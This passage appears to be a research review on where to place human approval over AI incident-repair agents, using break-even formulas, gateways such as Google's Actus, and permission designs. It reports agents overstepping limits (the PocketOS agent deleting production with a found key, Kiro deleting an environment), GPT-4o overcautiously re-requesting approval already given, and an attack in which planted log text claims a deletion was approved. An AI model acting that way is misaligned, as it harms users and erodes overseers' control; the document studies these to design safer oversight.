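Research on AI explanations often assumes what human reviewers will catch or miss without testing it. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) studies explanations that are well written but wrong. Its central assumption is that such explanations mislead the operators who read them, which the paper describes as plausible but untested in its setting.

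In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026), developers chose repairs for faults in machine-learning models, with an AI diagnosis for some cases and without one for others. The diagnosis was fully right in one of the four scenarios. In the other three, it named the right category of fault but the wrong root cause. This design can test whether a partly right diagnosis still helps, but not whether developers would reject one that named the wrong category.

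A wrong diagnosis can waste time even when a reliable check blocks the wrong repair. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) observed programmers whose fixes had to pass a program verifier, which checks code against a formal description of what it should do. Some tried an AI's mistaken fix, saw it fail, adjusted it and failed again. One participant tried a list of AI suggestions one by one and gave up before reaching the correct one. During an outage, each failed attempt would add to the delay.

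Interviews with engineers suggest that a diagnosis can also be accurate but miss the underlying cause. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that writes root-cause briefs for Kubernetes incidents, and reports interviews with six practitioners. In one incident, ARGUS correctly found that a job had failed because Kubernetes could not fetch a program image. A clean-up policy in AWS had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no access to AWS, and nothing in the brief alerted the engineer to this gap. Someone who approved a repair based on the brief might have restored the image, only for the policy to delete it again.

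### Ways to present the case

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends partly on what the screen shows. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence they needed to make a judgment. The table compares four ways to present a proposed restart of the checkout service.

| Presentation | What the engineer sees first | Mistake it could expose | Mistake it could leave hidden |
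|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion first | "Memory leak: restart the service" | A cause the engineer knows is impossible | A plausible but wrong cause |
| Evidence first | Memory use, error logs and recent releases | A diagnosis that does not fit the data | A fault in data the agent never collected |
| Rival causes side by side | Leak 60%, release 30%, database 10% | A repair that is dangerous if a less likely cause is the true one | A cause missing from the list |
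| Dry run | One service restarts and 40 open sessions end | The wrong target or an unexpectedly large blast radius | A wrong diagnosis with a harmless-looking repair |

Google's Incident Hypothesis gives engineers one lead with suggested steps for checking it, while its AI Alert emphasises verifiable facts, with links to the source data. A single lead is quicker to read, which matters when a service is down, but the engineer may then look only for evidence about that cause. Google's A/B test does not show which format makes a wrong diagnosis easier to catch.

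A stronger version of evidence-first review would have engineers write down their own diagnosis before seeing the agent's. Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier research on this approach, called cognitive forcing, as a way to reduce over-reliance. It makes the engineers' diagnosis more independent but adds to the delay.

*JustDiag!* (2026) proposes showing engineers the evidence, the alternatives and the uncertainty together. In other tasks, showing alternatives has had mixed results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, with or without seeing its top two answers. Seeing them clearly helped on questions the AI had got right, raising accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. On questions it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance, so there was little evidence that seeing two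 answers helped people reject a wrong one.

Agreement between agents can mislead reviewers too. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from two AIs. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time. The features that made people trust an explanation also differed from those that predicted a right answer. Telling reviewers that a second agent has confirmed the diagnosis could therefore lead them to catch fewer errors, especially if both agents read the same faulty monitor.

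Confidence labels need a clear meaning. ARGUS labels each brief by the quality of its evidence, but some of the engineers interviewed wanted to know whether the diagnosis was correct. A brief with strong evidence that Kubernetes could not fetch an image would get a good label, even though its diagnosis could still be wrong.

Hiding the agent's argument from reviewers may help. Anthropic withheld the agent's messages from its automated check so that they could not lead it to a bad decision. Including those messages and the output of the agent's tools made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Google's patch judge had a similar problem when it was given the repair agent's reasoning. Nobody has shown that human reviewers of repairs would also benefit, and an engineer without the agent's reasoning would have to reconstruct some of it.

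A dry run gives the reviewer information that is independent of the agent's account. If the PocketOS agent's deletion had gone through a dry run and a person had read the result, the word "production" could have exposed the mistake without further diagnosis. But a dry run doesn't predict whether a repair will fix the fault, only what the repair will do. For example, the preview of a restart looks the same whether the service has a memory leak or a bad release. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report whether Google's reviewers catch more wrong repairs with dry runs than without them.

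### Whether reviewers must keep repairing

Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that trying to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". They want engineers to design guardrails, curate test data and govern what agents may do, rather than respond to incidents directly. They also argue that reviewers who read every line of four to ten times as much code will tire and start rubber-stamping it, so people should review designs, intentions and policies instead.

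Bainbridge's second premise supports the opposite conclusion. If people learn how a system fails only by working on it, engineers who never repair anything will gradually lose the ability to judge a repair. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Today's on-call engineers are like those operators, since most learned by fixing systems themselves.

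Google's own setup strengthens this objection. AI Operator handles minor incidents alone, and its safety gateway passes an action to a person when the risk is high or the system is in an unusual state. Engineers are therefore left with the hard cases, without the easy ones they could have learned from. Google also relies on human experts to verify the incident records it uses to grade its agents, so a loss of skill could eventually affect the grading too.

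Part of the disagreement comes from treating skill as one thing. Bainbridge separated manual control skills from the cognitive skills that diagnosis requires. Google is probably right that an engineer can judge a rollback without remembering the command, but the engineer may still need to know from experience how the checkout service behaves after a bad release.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyses what practitioners write about code review, records the claim that reviewing AI-written code teaches people to spot subtle bugs. It also describes a feedback loop in which large volumes of such code make reviews shallower, and shallow reviews weaken the ability to review later. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) raises a similar worry that pathologists may lose the fluency needed to spot an AI's mistakes if it takes over their routine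 cases. By Bainbridge's reasoning, feedback on outcomes matters most, so an engineer who approves a restart and never hears whether the errors returned learns very little from it.

There is little evidence for either side. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, skilled programmers caught more defects than less skilled ones, while frequent users of agents caught no more than infrequent users. This fits Bainbridge's view that supervising work is no substitute for doing it. However, the study compared different people at one time rather than following how each person's skills changed.

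Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she also recommended teaching general strategies for investigating problems. A company with a repair agent could have engineers handle some minor incidents themselves, or diagnose past ones before seeing what the agent did. It could then plant wrong repairs among the approval requests in a test environment, and compare how often these engineers catch them with how often colleagues who only approve repairs do.

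## Where to place human review

Reviewers miss many wrong repairs, and customers wait during the review, so a company gains little by having engineers approve everything a repair agent does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky and reversible each action is.

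A company can put a checkpoint in at least six places. One uses an undo window, the period in which someone can still reverse a repair.

| Checkpoint | Mistake it can catch | Mistake it tends to miss | Delay during the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the diagnosis | The wrong cause | A bad repair for the right cause | Every repair waits, even a restart |
| On the chosen repair | A disproportionate repair or the wrong target | A plausible but wrong cause | Only the repairs under review wait |
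| Between stages of a gradual rollout | Harm that appears on the first few servers | Harm that appears slowly or only at full scale | Most customers wait at each pause |
| Before an undo window closes | Lost data that someone notices in time | Effects outside the system, such as sent e-mails | None |
| After repeated failed attempts | A cause missing from the agent's list | Repairs that only seem to work | None until the agent reaches the limit |
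| In advance, on a whole class of actions | Actions that are too dangerous whatever the diagnosis | Anything specific to the incident | None |

According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), deployed systems commonly use approval before an action, review after it, and triggers that stop the agent, for example when it is about to do something irreversible.

### When a review is worth the wait

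Suppose an engineer takes 15 minutes to answer the agent's request, read the evidence and decide, and customers cannot pay in the meantime. The review helps only if the repair is wrong and the engineer notices. It is therefore worthwhile when:

error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of delay

The error rate is the chance that the proposed repair is wrong, and the loss is the time wasted if the agent carries out a wrong repair. The break-even error rate, above which review saves time on average, is the review delay divided by the product of the catch rate and the loss. If review adds a 15-minute delay and catches 80% of wrong repairs, and a wrong restore of the checkout database wastes 180 minutes, the break-even error rate is 15 / (0.8 × 180), or 10.4%.

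| Repair | Loss if wrong (minutes) | Break-even with a catch rate of 0.8 | Break-even with a catch rate of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 2 | Never worth reviewing | Never worth reviewing |
| Rollback | 10 | Never worth reviewing | Never worth reviewing |
| Restore that wastes only time | 180 | 10.4% | 27.8% |
| Restore that permanently loses orders | 5,000 | 0.375% | 1% |

Even if every restart were wrong, a 15-minute review would save at most 1.6 minutes. But an agent whose restores were right 99% of the time would still need a reviewer if a wrong restore could do as much harm as 5,000 minutes of outage by destroying orders. The loss from a mistake varies far more between repairs than the error rate does between agents, so it is usually the better guide to where to place human review.

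Reviewers also reject some correct repairs, and the outage then continues while someone looks for another explanation. Including this cost gives:

error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of delay + (1 − error rate) × wrongful rejection rate × cost of a wrongful rejection

If the reviewer rejects 5% of correct restores and each rejection adds an hour, the break-even for the 180-minute restore rises from 10.4% to 12.2%. If the reviewer rejects 30% of correct restores, it rises to about 20%.

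The harm from delay depends on the fault. If only one customer in ten is unable to pay, a 15-minute wait for review does as much harm as 1.5 minutes of full outage. A restore would still take the whole shop down for three hours, so review is worthwhile if the agent's error rate is above about 1%. An agent should nearly always have to ask before making a drastic repair to a minor fault.

The formula treats each review separately, but reviews draw on the same engineers' attention. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that approval requests lower the quality of review when they come too often or under time pressure. Suppose a company that reviews restores starts reviewing restarts too, and the extra requests take up its engineers' time and reduce their catch rate from 0.8 to 0.3. If one restore in five is wrong, reviewing restores was worthwhile before the change but no longer is.

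### How the position changes the calculation

A review of the diagnosis delays every repair, including those that would waste almost no time if they failed. Knowing the true cause would save the checkout agent only 1.8 minutes on average, so a reviewer who took 15 minutes would prolong the outage even if the reviewer was never wrong. In the version where a restart makes a corrupted database worse, knowing the cause saves 11.8 minutes, which is still less than the review takes. Reviewing the diagnosis makes more sense before the agent writes a patch, because a restart or rollback has usually let customers pay again by then, and a developer who corrects the diagnosis saves the agent from writing the wrong patch.

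*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a fixed checkpoint when people know in advance that a step needs oversight, and escalation when the agent's reliability varies from case to case. A company following this advice would require human review before every restore, because the possible loss is large however confident the agent is. The agent would escalate a diagnosis to a person only when the evidence conflicts.

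In a gradual rollout, the agent repairs a few servers first. Suppose the checkout service runs on 20 servers, and the agent repairs one and then waits for an engineer. A wrong repair can directly harm only a twentieth of the customers. But the wait does nearly as much harm as a review beforehand, because customers on the other 19 servers still cannot pay. The advantage is that the engineer has better evidence and can see whether the errors stopped on the repaired server, which is easier than judging an argument about their cause.

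Software can make the same comparison faster. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the usual waiting periods between stages to become bottlenecks as the number of code changes grows, and want automated checks to determine when a rollout may continue. A person would then need to review only unclear comparisons. None of this helps with restoring a single database, because the restore has no stages.

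If a repair can be undone for some time afterward, the agent can act immediately and a person can review the result later. For example, the agent could restore the backup onto a new disk and keep the old one for 48 hours. An engineer who finds the next morning that the old database was healthy can copy back the orders missing from the backup. Customers don't have to wait for this review, but it can't reverse any damage that has become permanent by then.

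Suppose a wrong restore costs 5,000 if nobody reverses it, and undoing it the next morning recovers 4,000. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong restores, reviewing beforehand is better than reviewing afterwards only if more than about 1.9% of restores are wrong. A company can also do both, since the second review adds only the engineer's time.

Software can also look for damage after each action. In the system described in *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), the agent checks its own work. If, for example, it finds that it has just copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, it deletes the copy and abandons its original task. The system detected more than 90% of incidents in tests on coding, robotic and computer-use agents. But because the agent judges its own actions, the misunderstanding that caused an incident may also make the agent miss it. If a repair agent abandoned its task, the service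 might still be down, so that would be a natural point to call a person.

Failed attempts change the error rate. The checkout example assumed that the cause must be a leak, a faulty release or a corrupted database. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of another cause, such as an expired security certificate, and the other three probabilities shrink proportionally, to 57%, 28.5% and 9.5%. If the restart and the rollback both fail, only the corrupted database and the other cause remain, and the chance that it is the other cause rises to 5 / 14.5, or 34%. Restoring the database would then be wrong about a third of the time, so a review is worthwhile even with a catch rate of 0.3.

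Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes a circuit breaker that stops the agent and hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs to the same component, repeated refusals by the safety rules, or a change that does not improve the signal that triggered it. Bilal and colleagues would also stop the agent when required evidence is missing or observations keep contradicting each other. None of these rules would catch an agent that restarts a leaking service 32 times a day, because every restart clears the alert. The company also needs to limit the number of repairs, whether or not they succeed, as Podala Narasimha does with a cap on changes in each time period.

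The last option is to review a class of actions before any incident. An engineer might allow the agent to restart the checkout service up to three times a day, as long as other copies of it are running. If the decision takes an hour and covers 200 restarts, that is 18 seconds of review per restart, none of it during an outage. This is the only way to make reviewing restarts worthwhile. But the engineer has to decide without knowing what will go wrong, so the permission should depend on conditions that software can check before each restart.

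Podala Narasimha sets an agent's permissions by environment. In development, the agent may change things freely but needs approval to delete them. In production, it needs approval for any direct change and may not delete anything. The software that enforces these permissions has to look up the environment itself, because an agent can be wrong about where it is working, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

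### A controller that decides when to ask

Fixed rules cannot account for how doubtful a diagnosis is or how busy the engineers are. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that uses both. Another program supplies a diagnosis and a confidence level, and the controller then chooses whether to apply one of the available repairs, wait for more evidence, do nothing, or escalate.

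Dai and colleagues model the choice as a constrained Markov decision process. As in the POMDP described earlier, the controller looks for the policy with the best expected result over a sequence of actions. The difference is that it must also keep a second quantity within a budget. A repair that resolves the incident earns 1 point, a partial repair or an escalation earns 0, and a failed repair loses points. The second quantity is the number of false remediations, and the controller has to solve:

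maximise expected reward, subject to expected false remediations ≤ budget

Dai and colleagues set the failure budget at 10%. The budget lets the company state directly how many failures it will accept, whereas a simple penalty would let the controller offset failures with enough successes.

The controller calculates three risk scores for each repair:

- **Blast radius** estimates how many services the repair will disturb. The controller learns this from a map of which services depend on each other and from which ones showed trouble within 60 seconds of past repairs.
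- **Irreversibility** is one minus the estimated chance that a rollback would succeed in time.
- **Uncertainty** measures how much five models, each trained on a different sample of past incidents, disagree about the result.

If any score exceeds its threshold, the controller rejects the repair. Combining the scores into one number could hide a serious risk. For example, restarting a database and clearing a cache might both have a 70% chance of success, but Dai and colleagues give restarting the database a blast radius of 0.70 and clearing the cache 0.10.

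The controller ranks the remaining repairs by their expected results, based partly on the eight most similar past incidents. An adaptive gate then estimates the benefit of calling a person, based on the confidence of the diagnosis, the severity of the incident, the importance of the service and the on-call engineers' current workload. The controller carries out the best repair only if it scores higher than calling a person.

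In one case, a network fault cut off a payment service. The standard runbook would have restarted the service, at the risk of corrupting payments in progress. The controller gave the restart an irreversibility score of 0.59, above the threshold of 0.55, and rejected it. It drained the service's connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds. The irreversibility filter worked as intended, but it would have allowed the restart if the threshold had been 0.60.

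Dai and colleagues tested the controller on Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system made up of 41 services. They injected 11 kinds of fault and allowed 12 kinds of repair.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False remediation rate | Decisions escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without risk checks | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Controller without the risk filter | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |
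| Controller with a fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Full controller | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The full controller had the lowest false remediation rate and resolved the most incidents. When Dai and colleagues adjusted the methods so that each escalated about 34% of decisions, its rate was still the lowest, at 11.4% compared with 14.1% for the fixed threshold.

But 11.2% is above the 10% budget. Dai and colleagues also tested a 5% budget, which the controller exceeded with a rate of 7.8%, and a 20% budget, which it met with a rate of 16.2%. They call the budget a hard requirement but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee it, since nobody can verify that the training data cover every situation the controller will encounter. A company that needed a rate below 10% would have to set a lower budget and measure the result.

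The comparison with the runbook may also make the controller look better than it is. The budget applies to all decisions, including escalations. If the reported rates do as well, the controller carried out repairs in at most 63.5% of decisions, and at least 17.6% of those repairs were false remediations, which is hardly better than the runbook's 18.3%. A runbook that escalated the same share of cases at random would make false remediations in about 11.6% of all decisions. Most of the improvement over the runbook would then come from acting less often, although this would not explain why the controller beat other methods that escalated equally often.

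No real engineers took part in the experiment. The controller learned from a program that imitated operators and chose a repair at random a quarter of the time. Dai and colleagues count an incident as resolved if a person fixes it after escalation, but they do not explain how they decided whether that person would have succeeded. The experiment therefore cannot show whether engineers could handle more than a third of all decisions.

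The adaptive gate's response to busy engineers is the most questionable part of the design. As load rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of decisions it escalated fell from 27.8% to 2.8%. With the fixed threshold, the share also fell, from 37.1% to 7.2%. Dai and colleagues present this as saving human attention for ambiguous cases, but do not report the false remediation rate at each load. Engineers are busiest in large outages, when the system is often in an unfamiliar state and healthy servers have little spare capacity.

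The gate may have learned this behaviour from selection bias in the training data. The simulated operators were more likely to escalate doubtful cases when they were busy, so the repairs they carried out under heavy load were probably safer. A gate trained on whether those repairs failed could learn to associate heavy load with low risk.

It makes sense to escalate somewhat less when engineers are busy, because they take longer to answer. If the delay rises from 15 to 45 minutes, reviewing the 180-minute restore is worthwhile only above an error rate of 31%. For the restore that permanently loses orders, the threshold is still only 1.1%. The risk filter would block some irreversible repairs even under heavy load, but a company could also exempt such repairs from the gate.

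The filter gave some protection against misdiagnosis. When Dai and colleagues replaced the true cause with a random one in 10% of incidents, the controller's false remediation rate rose to 12.8%, while the runbook's rose to 20.6%. With 30% of incidents altered, the controller's rate was 15.1%. However, an agent's real mistakes tend to be more plausible than a random diagnosis, which usually conflicts with the other evidence.

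### Google's safety gateway

Google's safety gateway, called Actus, uses checks on the proposed action to decide whether a person must approve it. An agent such as AI Operator chooses from a list of permitted mitigations, and Actus turns its request into an exact plan. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Actus then runs several checks before it changes anything:

- It does a dry run.
- It confirms that the action relates to an open incident.
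- It looks for other actions in progress that could conflict with this one.

If an agent asks to act without approval but Actus detects elevated risk or an unusual system state, Actus downgrades the request and sends it to an engineer. Google therefore doesn't need a fixed rule for whether an action such as draining traffic, which is riskier at peak times, requires review.

After an action, Actus monitors whether it succeeded. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act alone across the whole company. This addresses a problem in the Facebook and Amazon outages, where engineers had to stop automated repairs before they could finish their own repairs. The button needs to work when the systems around it are failing, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not describe how Google ensures that it does.

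The check for conflicting actions could prevent some of the damage from outdated information, such as when one agent deploys a release while another rolls it back. The check for an open incident would stop an agent from restarting services for no stated reason, but it is weaker because a false alarm can also open an incident.

Google assesses risk from the state of the system, including current deployments, other active incidents, the time of day and how much more failure the service's reliability target allows. Actus uses these factors to estimate how much damage an action could do (the loss in the break-even formula), but it does not estimate the chance that the diagnosis is wrong (the error rate). A repair that looks harmless but addresses the wrong cause could therefore pass every check.

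In a large outage, Google's gateway would tend to send more requests to people because the system is in an unusual state, while Dai and colleagues' controller would tend to send fewer because the people are busy. Google's approach is safer for repairs that could cause permanent damage, but it could leave engineers with a queue of minor requests when they have the least time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report how often Actus downgrades a request, how long engineers take to answer, or how many requests they reject.

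### Enforcing a checkpoint through permissions

Instructing an agent to ask before it deletes anything does not guarantee that it will ask. The instruction is only part of the text that the model reads, and other text can outweigh it. For example, an attacker could write a log line or support ticket saying that someone has already approved the deletion. The agent can also misread the instruction or fail to apply it.

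*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compared written instructions with checks that run outside the model. The study tested seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and software operations. In 120 tasks, the agent lacked something it needed before acting, such as a required detail or the user's authorisation. In the other 24, it had everything it needed and was supposed to go ahead. The external software intercepted each command and blocked it if a detail was missing, the software could not confirm the system's state, or the user had not approved the action. Results for four of the models were as follows.

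| Model | Hazardous tasks blocked: instructions only | Hazardous tasks blocked: external checks | Authorised tasks completed: instructions only | Authorised tasks completed: external checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 90.0% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 90.0% | 8.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 90.8% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 75.0% |

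The external checks blocked more hazardous tasks than written instructions alone for all seven models. With written instructions alone, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. During an outage, an engineer would have to approve the same rollback repeatedly while customers waited. The external checks avoided this problem for most models, although Llama completed slightly fewer authorised tasks with them than with instructions alone.

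The checks did not block about one hazardous task in ten. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute this to the agent declining to act, which left no command to block, so these tasks do not represent damage done. One of the three checks uses a second language model to judge from the conversation whether the user gave permission. A company can avoid that source of error by recording approval as a button press tied to a particular command.

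Podala Narasimha proposes that, for agents running on Kubernetes, a gateway suspend the agent's command until an engineer approves it. The engineer sees who requested the command, the reason, its exact details and the result of a dry run. The approval expires after a limited time and applies only to that command, so the agent cannot use it for anything else. This works best when the command is specific, such as a rollback to version 5.1 rather than to "the previous version", which may have changed by the time the engineer approves.

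In this design, the agent has no network connection to the part of Kubernetes that makes changes. It must send commands through the gateway, and Kubernetes then checks them again. One rule blocks any request from an agent's account to delete a program or reduce its running copies to zero. Such a request would fail even if an attacker completely controlled the agent's output.

The rule identifies agents by their accounts, so it would not stop an agent that had found a person's key, as the PocketOS agent found Crane's. Podala Narasimha therefore keeps keys in separate programs that never show them to the agent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require agents at Google to have their own identities and only the permissions they need, when they need them. With these restrictions, Kiro could not have used an engineer's broad role to delete an environment.

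An action can be within an agent's permissions and still be a mistake. Podala Narasimha acknowledges this for restarts, leaves the judgement to human approval, and reports no measurements of the design. In a walkthrough, an agent proposes restarting a production checkout service, and an on-call engineer has to approve it. By the break-even formula, this review would prolong the outage unless a wrong restart could do far more than 2 minutes of damage.

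### Amazon's peer review

After the Kiro outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon did not specify in its statement whether a second person approves an engineer's access to production or each change that the engineer or agent makes there. A review of access might catch an overly broad role, which Amazon blames for the outage. But it happens before the agent proposes a change, so it could not catch a decision to delete and recreate an environment.

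Reviewing individual changes could catch that decision. If a wrong deletion causes a 13-hour outage, then by the break-even formula, a 15-minute review that catches 80% of errors is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds 2.4%. The threshold is lower if the original fault is minor, because waiting then does little harm. Reviewing every change would be harder to justify, since most changes can do much less damage. Amazon has not published how long its reviews take or what share of mistakes they catch.

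Accounts differ on which AI-assisted changes need extra review in Amazon's retail business. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, describes a Financial Times report that the company would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Rogelberg that those engineers need no such approval, and later called reports of new approval requirements false. Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* mentions reports of a plan for "controlled friction", meaning extra checks on AI-assisted changes to critical parts of the retail platform. All these accounts would fit if Amazon discussed a proposal but did not adopt it.

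Of the two reported rules, senior sign-off depends on who makes a change, so a junior engineer's harmless edit would need approval but a senior engineer's deletion would not. The other rule, extra checks on critical systems, depends on how much damage a mistake could do, which is closer to the break-even formula.

One of the retail incidents also shows the limits of adding a reviewer. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, so a person was already in a position to catch the mistake. A second engineer who checked the advice against the same wiki would probably have agreed with it. Bilal and colleagues propose recording the source and validity period of every document an agent relies on, and whether newer evidence exists. A reviewer could then notice an outdated page without already knowing the right answer.

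### Does waiting for approval prolong outages?

Customers cannot pay while an engineer reviews a repair. Papapanagiotou and colleagues keep AI Alert's search for evidence brief for the same reason. This delay is a good reason not to review restarts and most rollbacks, so the break-even formula excludes them. It is a weaker reason not to review a restore, because 15 minutes of review makes a three-hour repair only a twelfth longer.

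Much of the review can also happen while the agent is doing other work. The checkout agent spends 12 minutes on a restart and a rollback before it needs to restore anything, and it could request approval for the restore during that time.

| When the agent asks an engineer to review the restore | Extra delay before the restore | Share of incidents that interrupt the engineer | Break-even error rate |
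|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 minutes | 100% | 2.1% |
| After the restart fails | 5 minutes | 40% | 3.5% |
| After the rollback fails | 15 minutes | 10% | 10.4% |

Waiting to ask the engineer until the restart fails looks like a good compromise, since it removes two-thirds of the delay and most of the unnecessary requests. The engineer should still see the result of the rollback before the restore begins, because a failed rollback is also evidence.

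An agent can also limit the damage while it waits for review. It might turn off a faulty feature, or stop new orders from reaching a database that seems to be corrupted. This matters most when delay makes the fault worse. If damaged records spread and each minute of waiting adds two minutes to the later repair, a 15-minute review delays recovery by 45 minutes, and the break-even for a restore rises to 31%. Pausing new orders stops the spread, and an engineer can undo the pause in seconds.

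Cutting the review delay from 15 minutes to 5 lowers the break-even threshold as much as tripling the catch rate, and a rate that is already 0.8 cannot be tripled. Bilal and colleagues suggest giving the reviewer a standard package instead of the agent's whole transcript. It contains the proposed change, the conditions it depends on, the completed checks, the gradual rollout plan, the rollback triggers, and links to the evidence. They do not test whether it helps engineers decide faster or better.

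The hardest case is when nobody answers a request for review. If the agent goes ahead after a timeout, repairs go unreviewed whenever the engineers are asleep or overwhelmed. If it waits forever, a missed message can extend an outage by hours. For most repairs, the agent can call another engineer and use a reversible mitigation in the meantime. When only an irreversible repair is left, waiting is usually better, because it prolongs the outage but avoids the risk of permanently losing data such as customer orders.

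### Matching repairs to checkpoints

The table below applies these results to common repairs. A company would have to adjust it to its own losses and response times.

| Repair | Where to put the review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a service that holds no unsaved data | In advance, with a limit on restarts per day | A wrong restart costs less than the wait |
| Draining traffic or turning off a feature flag | In advance, with an automatic capacity check that calls a person if it fails | Engineers can reverse it quickly, but it may overload healthy servers |
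| Rolling back a release | In advance if the release contains only the faulty change, otherwise on the chosen repair | A rollback may remove security fixes, or the old version may be unable to read new data |
| Restarting a service that holds unsaved data | On the chosen repair | The restart may lose or corrupt transactions in progress |
| Restoring a database or rebuilding an environment | On the chosen repair, and again before anyone deletes the old copy | The loss is large, and the old copy allows an undo |
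| Deleting data or backups | The agent has no permission, and a person does it if necessary | Almost any error rate is too high |
| Patching source code | On the pull request, then between stages of the rollout | Customers are usually not waiting if a mitigation is in place |
| Any further repair after two different ones have failed | On the diagnosis | The true cause may not be on the agent's list |

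## Evidence needed before review is removed

An agent's good record is evidence only about the kind of decision it covers. Suppose a company has an engineer approve every database restore at first, then considers dropping the approval because the agent has restarted services 500 times without a mistake. Those restarts don't show that the agent can tell a corrupted database from a broken monitor.

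A claim that an agent can be trusted should therefore specify one class of incident, one set of repairs and one version of the agent. For example, a claim might be "Version 3 may restart the checkout service without approval if memory use has climbed for a day and another copy of the service is running." A version includes the instructions, tools and documents the agent uses as well as its language model. RCAFlow, for instance, lost most of its accuracy without its rules, although its model stayed the same.

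Krentsel and colleagues propose keeping each such claim in a written "assurance argument", along with the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it, the approved scope, the people responsible and the conditions that would invalidate it. One assumption behind the restart permission is that the checkout service holds no unsaved data. If a developer later changes the service to keep shopping baskets in memory, an engineer can see from the document that the permission no longer applies.

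### Google's autonomy levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five autonomy levels by the steps that software may take without a person.

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve the repair | Carry it out | Direct a recovery with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
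| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Promotion to L1 requires little more than working tools that engineers use. For L2, the agent must reliably propose correct repairs and have a safe way to carry them out. Google demands much more evidence for L3, which removes the person's approval. The agent must show "sustained, statistically significant success rates" on incidents that human experts have checked, and it gains permission only for specific, well-defined scenarios. At L4, the agent must also handle incidents that need a series of repairs, changing its plan as the results come in.

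Google runs AI Operator at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't publish the success rate or the number of incidents that L3 requires. Statistical significance alone is not enough to set either requirement. An agent that gets 90 of 100 cases right does significantly better than 80%, but it still gets one in ten wrong.

Success at L3 is also weak evidence that an agent will succeed at L4. By the time an agent starts a third repair, it has already tried the most likely explanations without success, so the case is harder than most in its record.

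### Bronze, silver and gold data

To grade an agent on past incidents, Google needs to know the right repair for each one. It sorts its answers by quality:

- **Bronze:** A program assigns the answer by rules of thumb.
- **Silver:** A program assigns the answer, with a confidence level that Google has calibrated against gold data and a minimum standard of quality.
- **Gold:** Human experts have verified the answer.

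Experts can't check every incident, so Google gives them a varied sample and uses the results to estimate how often the silver answers are wrong. Suppose an agent agrees with the silver answer in 95% of incidents, and experts find that 4% of silver answers are wrong. The agent's true error rate could be anywhere from 1%, if it was right every time the silver answer was wrong, to 9%, if it made the same mistakes as the silver answers. Nobody could use silver answers with this error rate to show that an agent is wrong in fewer than 1% of incidents.

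Gold answers can contain mistakes too. When an on-call engineer marks an incident as mitigated, Google's software suggests a precise description of the mitigation, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects it. This saves a lot of tedious work, but an engineer who accepts suggestions too readily will copy the software's errors into the gold data. The gold answer also records only the repair the engineer made, so an agent that chose a less disruptive repair that would also have worked would be marked wrong.

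Google also uses its nightly tests to help decide whether to release a new version of an agent. The set of incidents keeps changing, so a higher score may only mean that this week's incidents were easier. A fair comparison has to run the old and new versions on the same set.

In one case that AI Operator got wrong, the language model that grades it wrote a critique and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent. Once developers have used an incident to improve the agent, a correct answer on it is no longer good evidence that the agent can handle new ones. Krentsel and colleagues recommend basing the final evaluation on cases that developers have never used.

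### Replay, shadow running, injected faults and supervised operation

For new software, Krentsel and colleagues recommend starting with replay and simulation, then shadow running, then release to a small group of users, and then to everyone else in stages. Before exposing any users, engineers would also inject faults to check that containment and recovery work. Much the same sequence suits a repair agent.

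| Evidence | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
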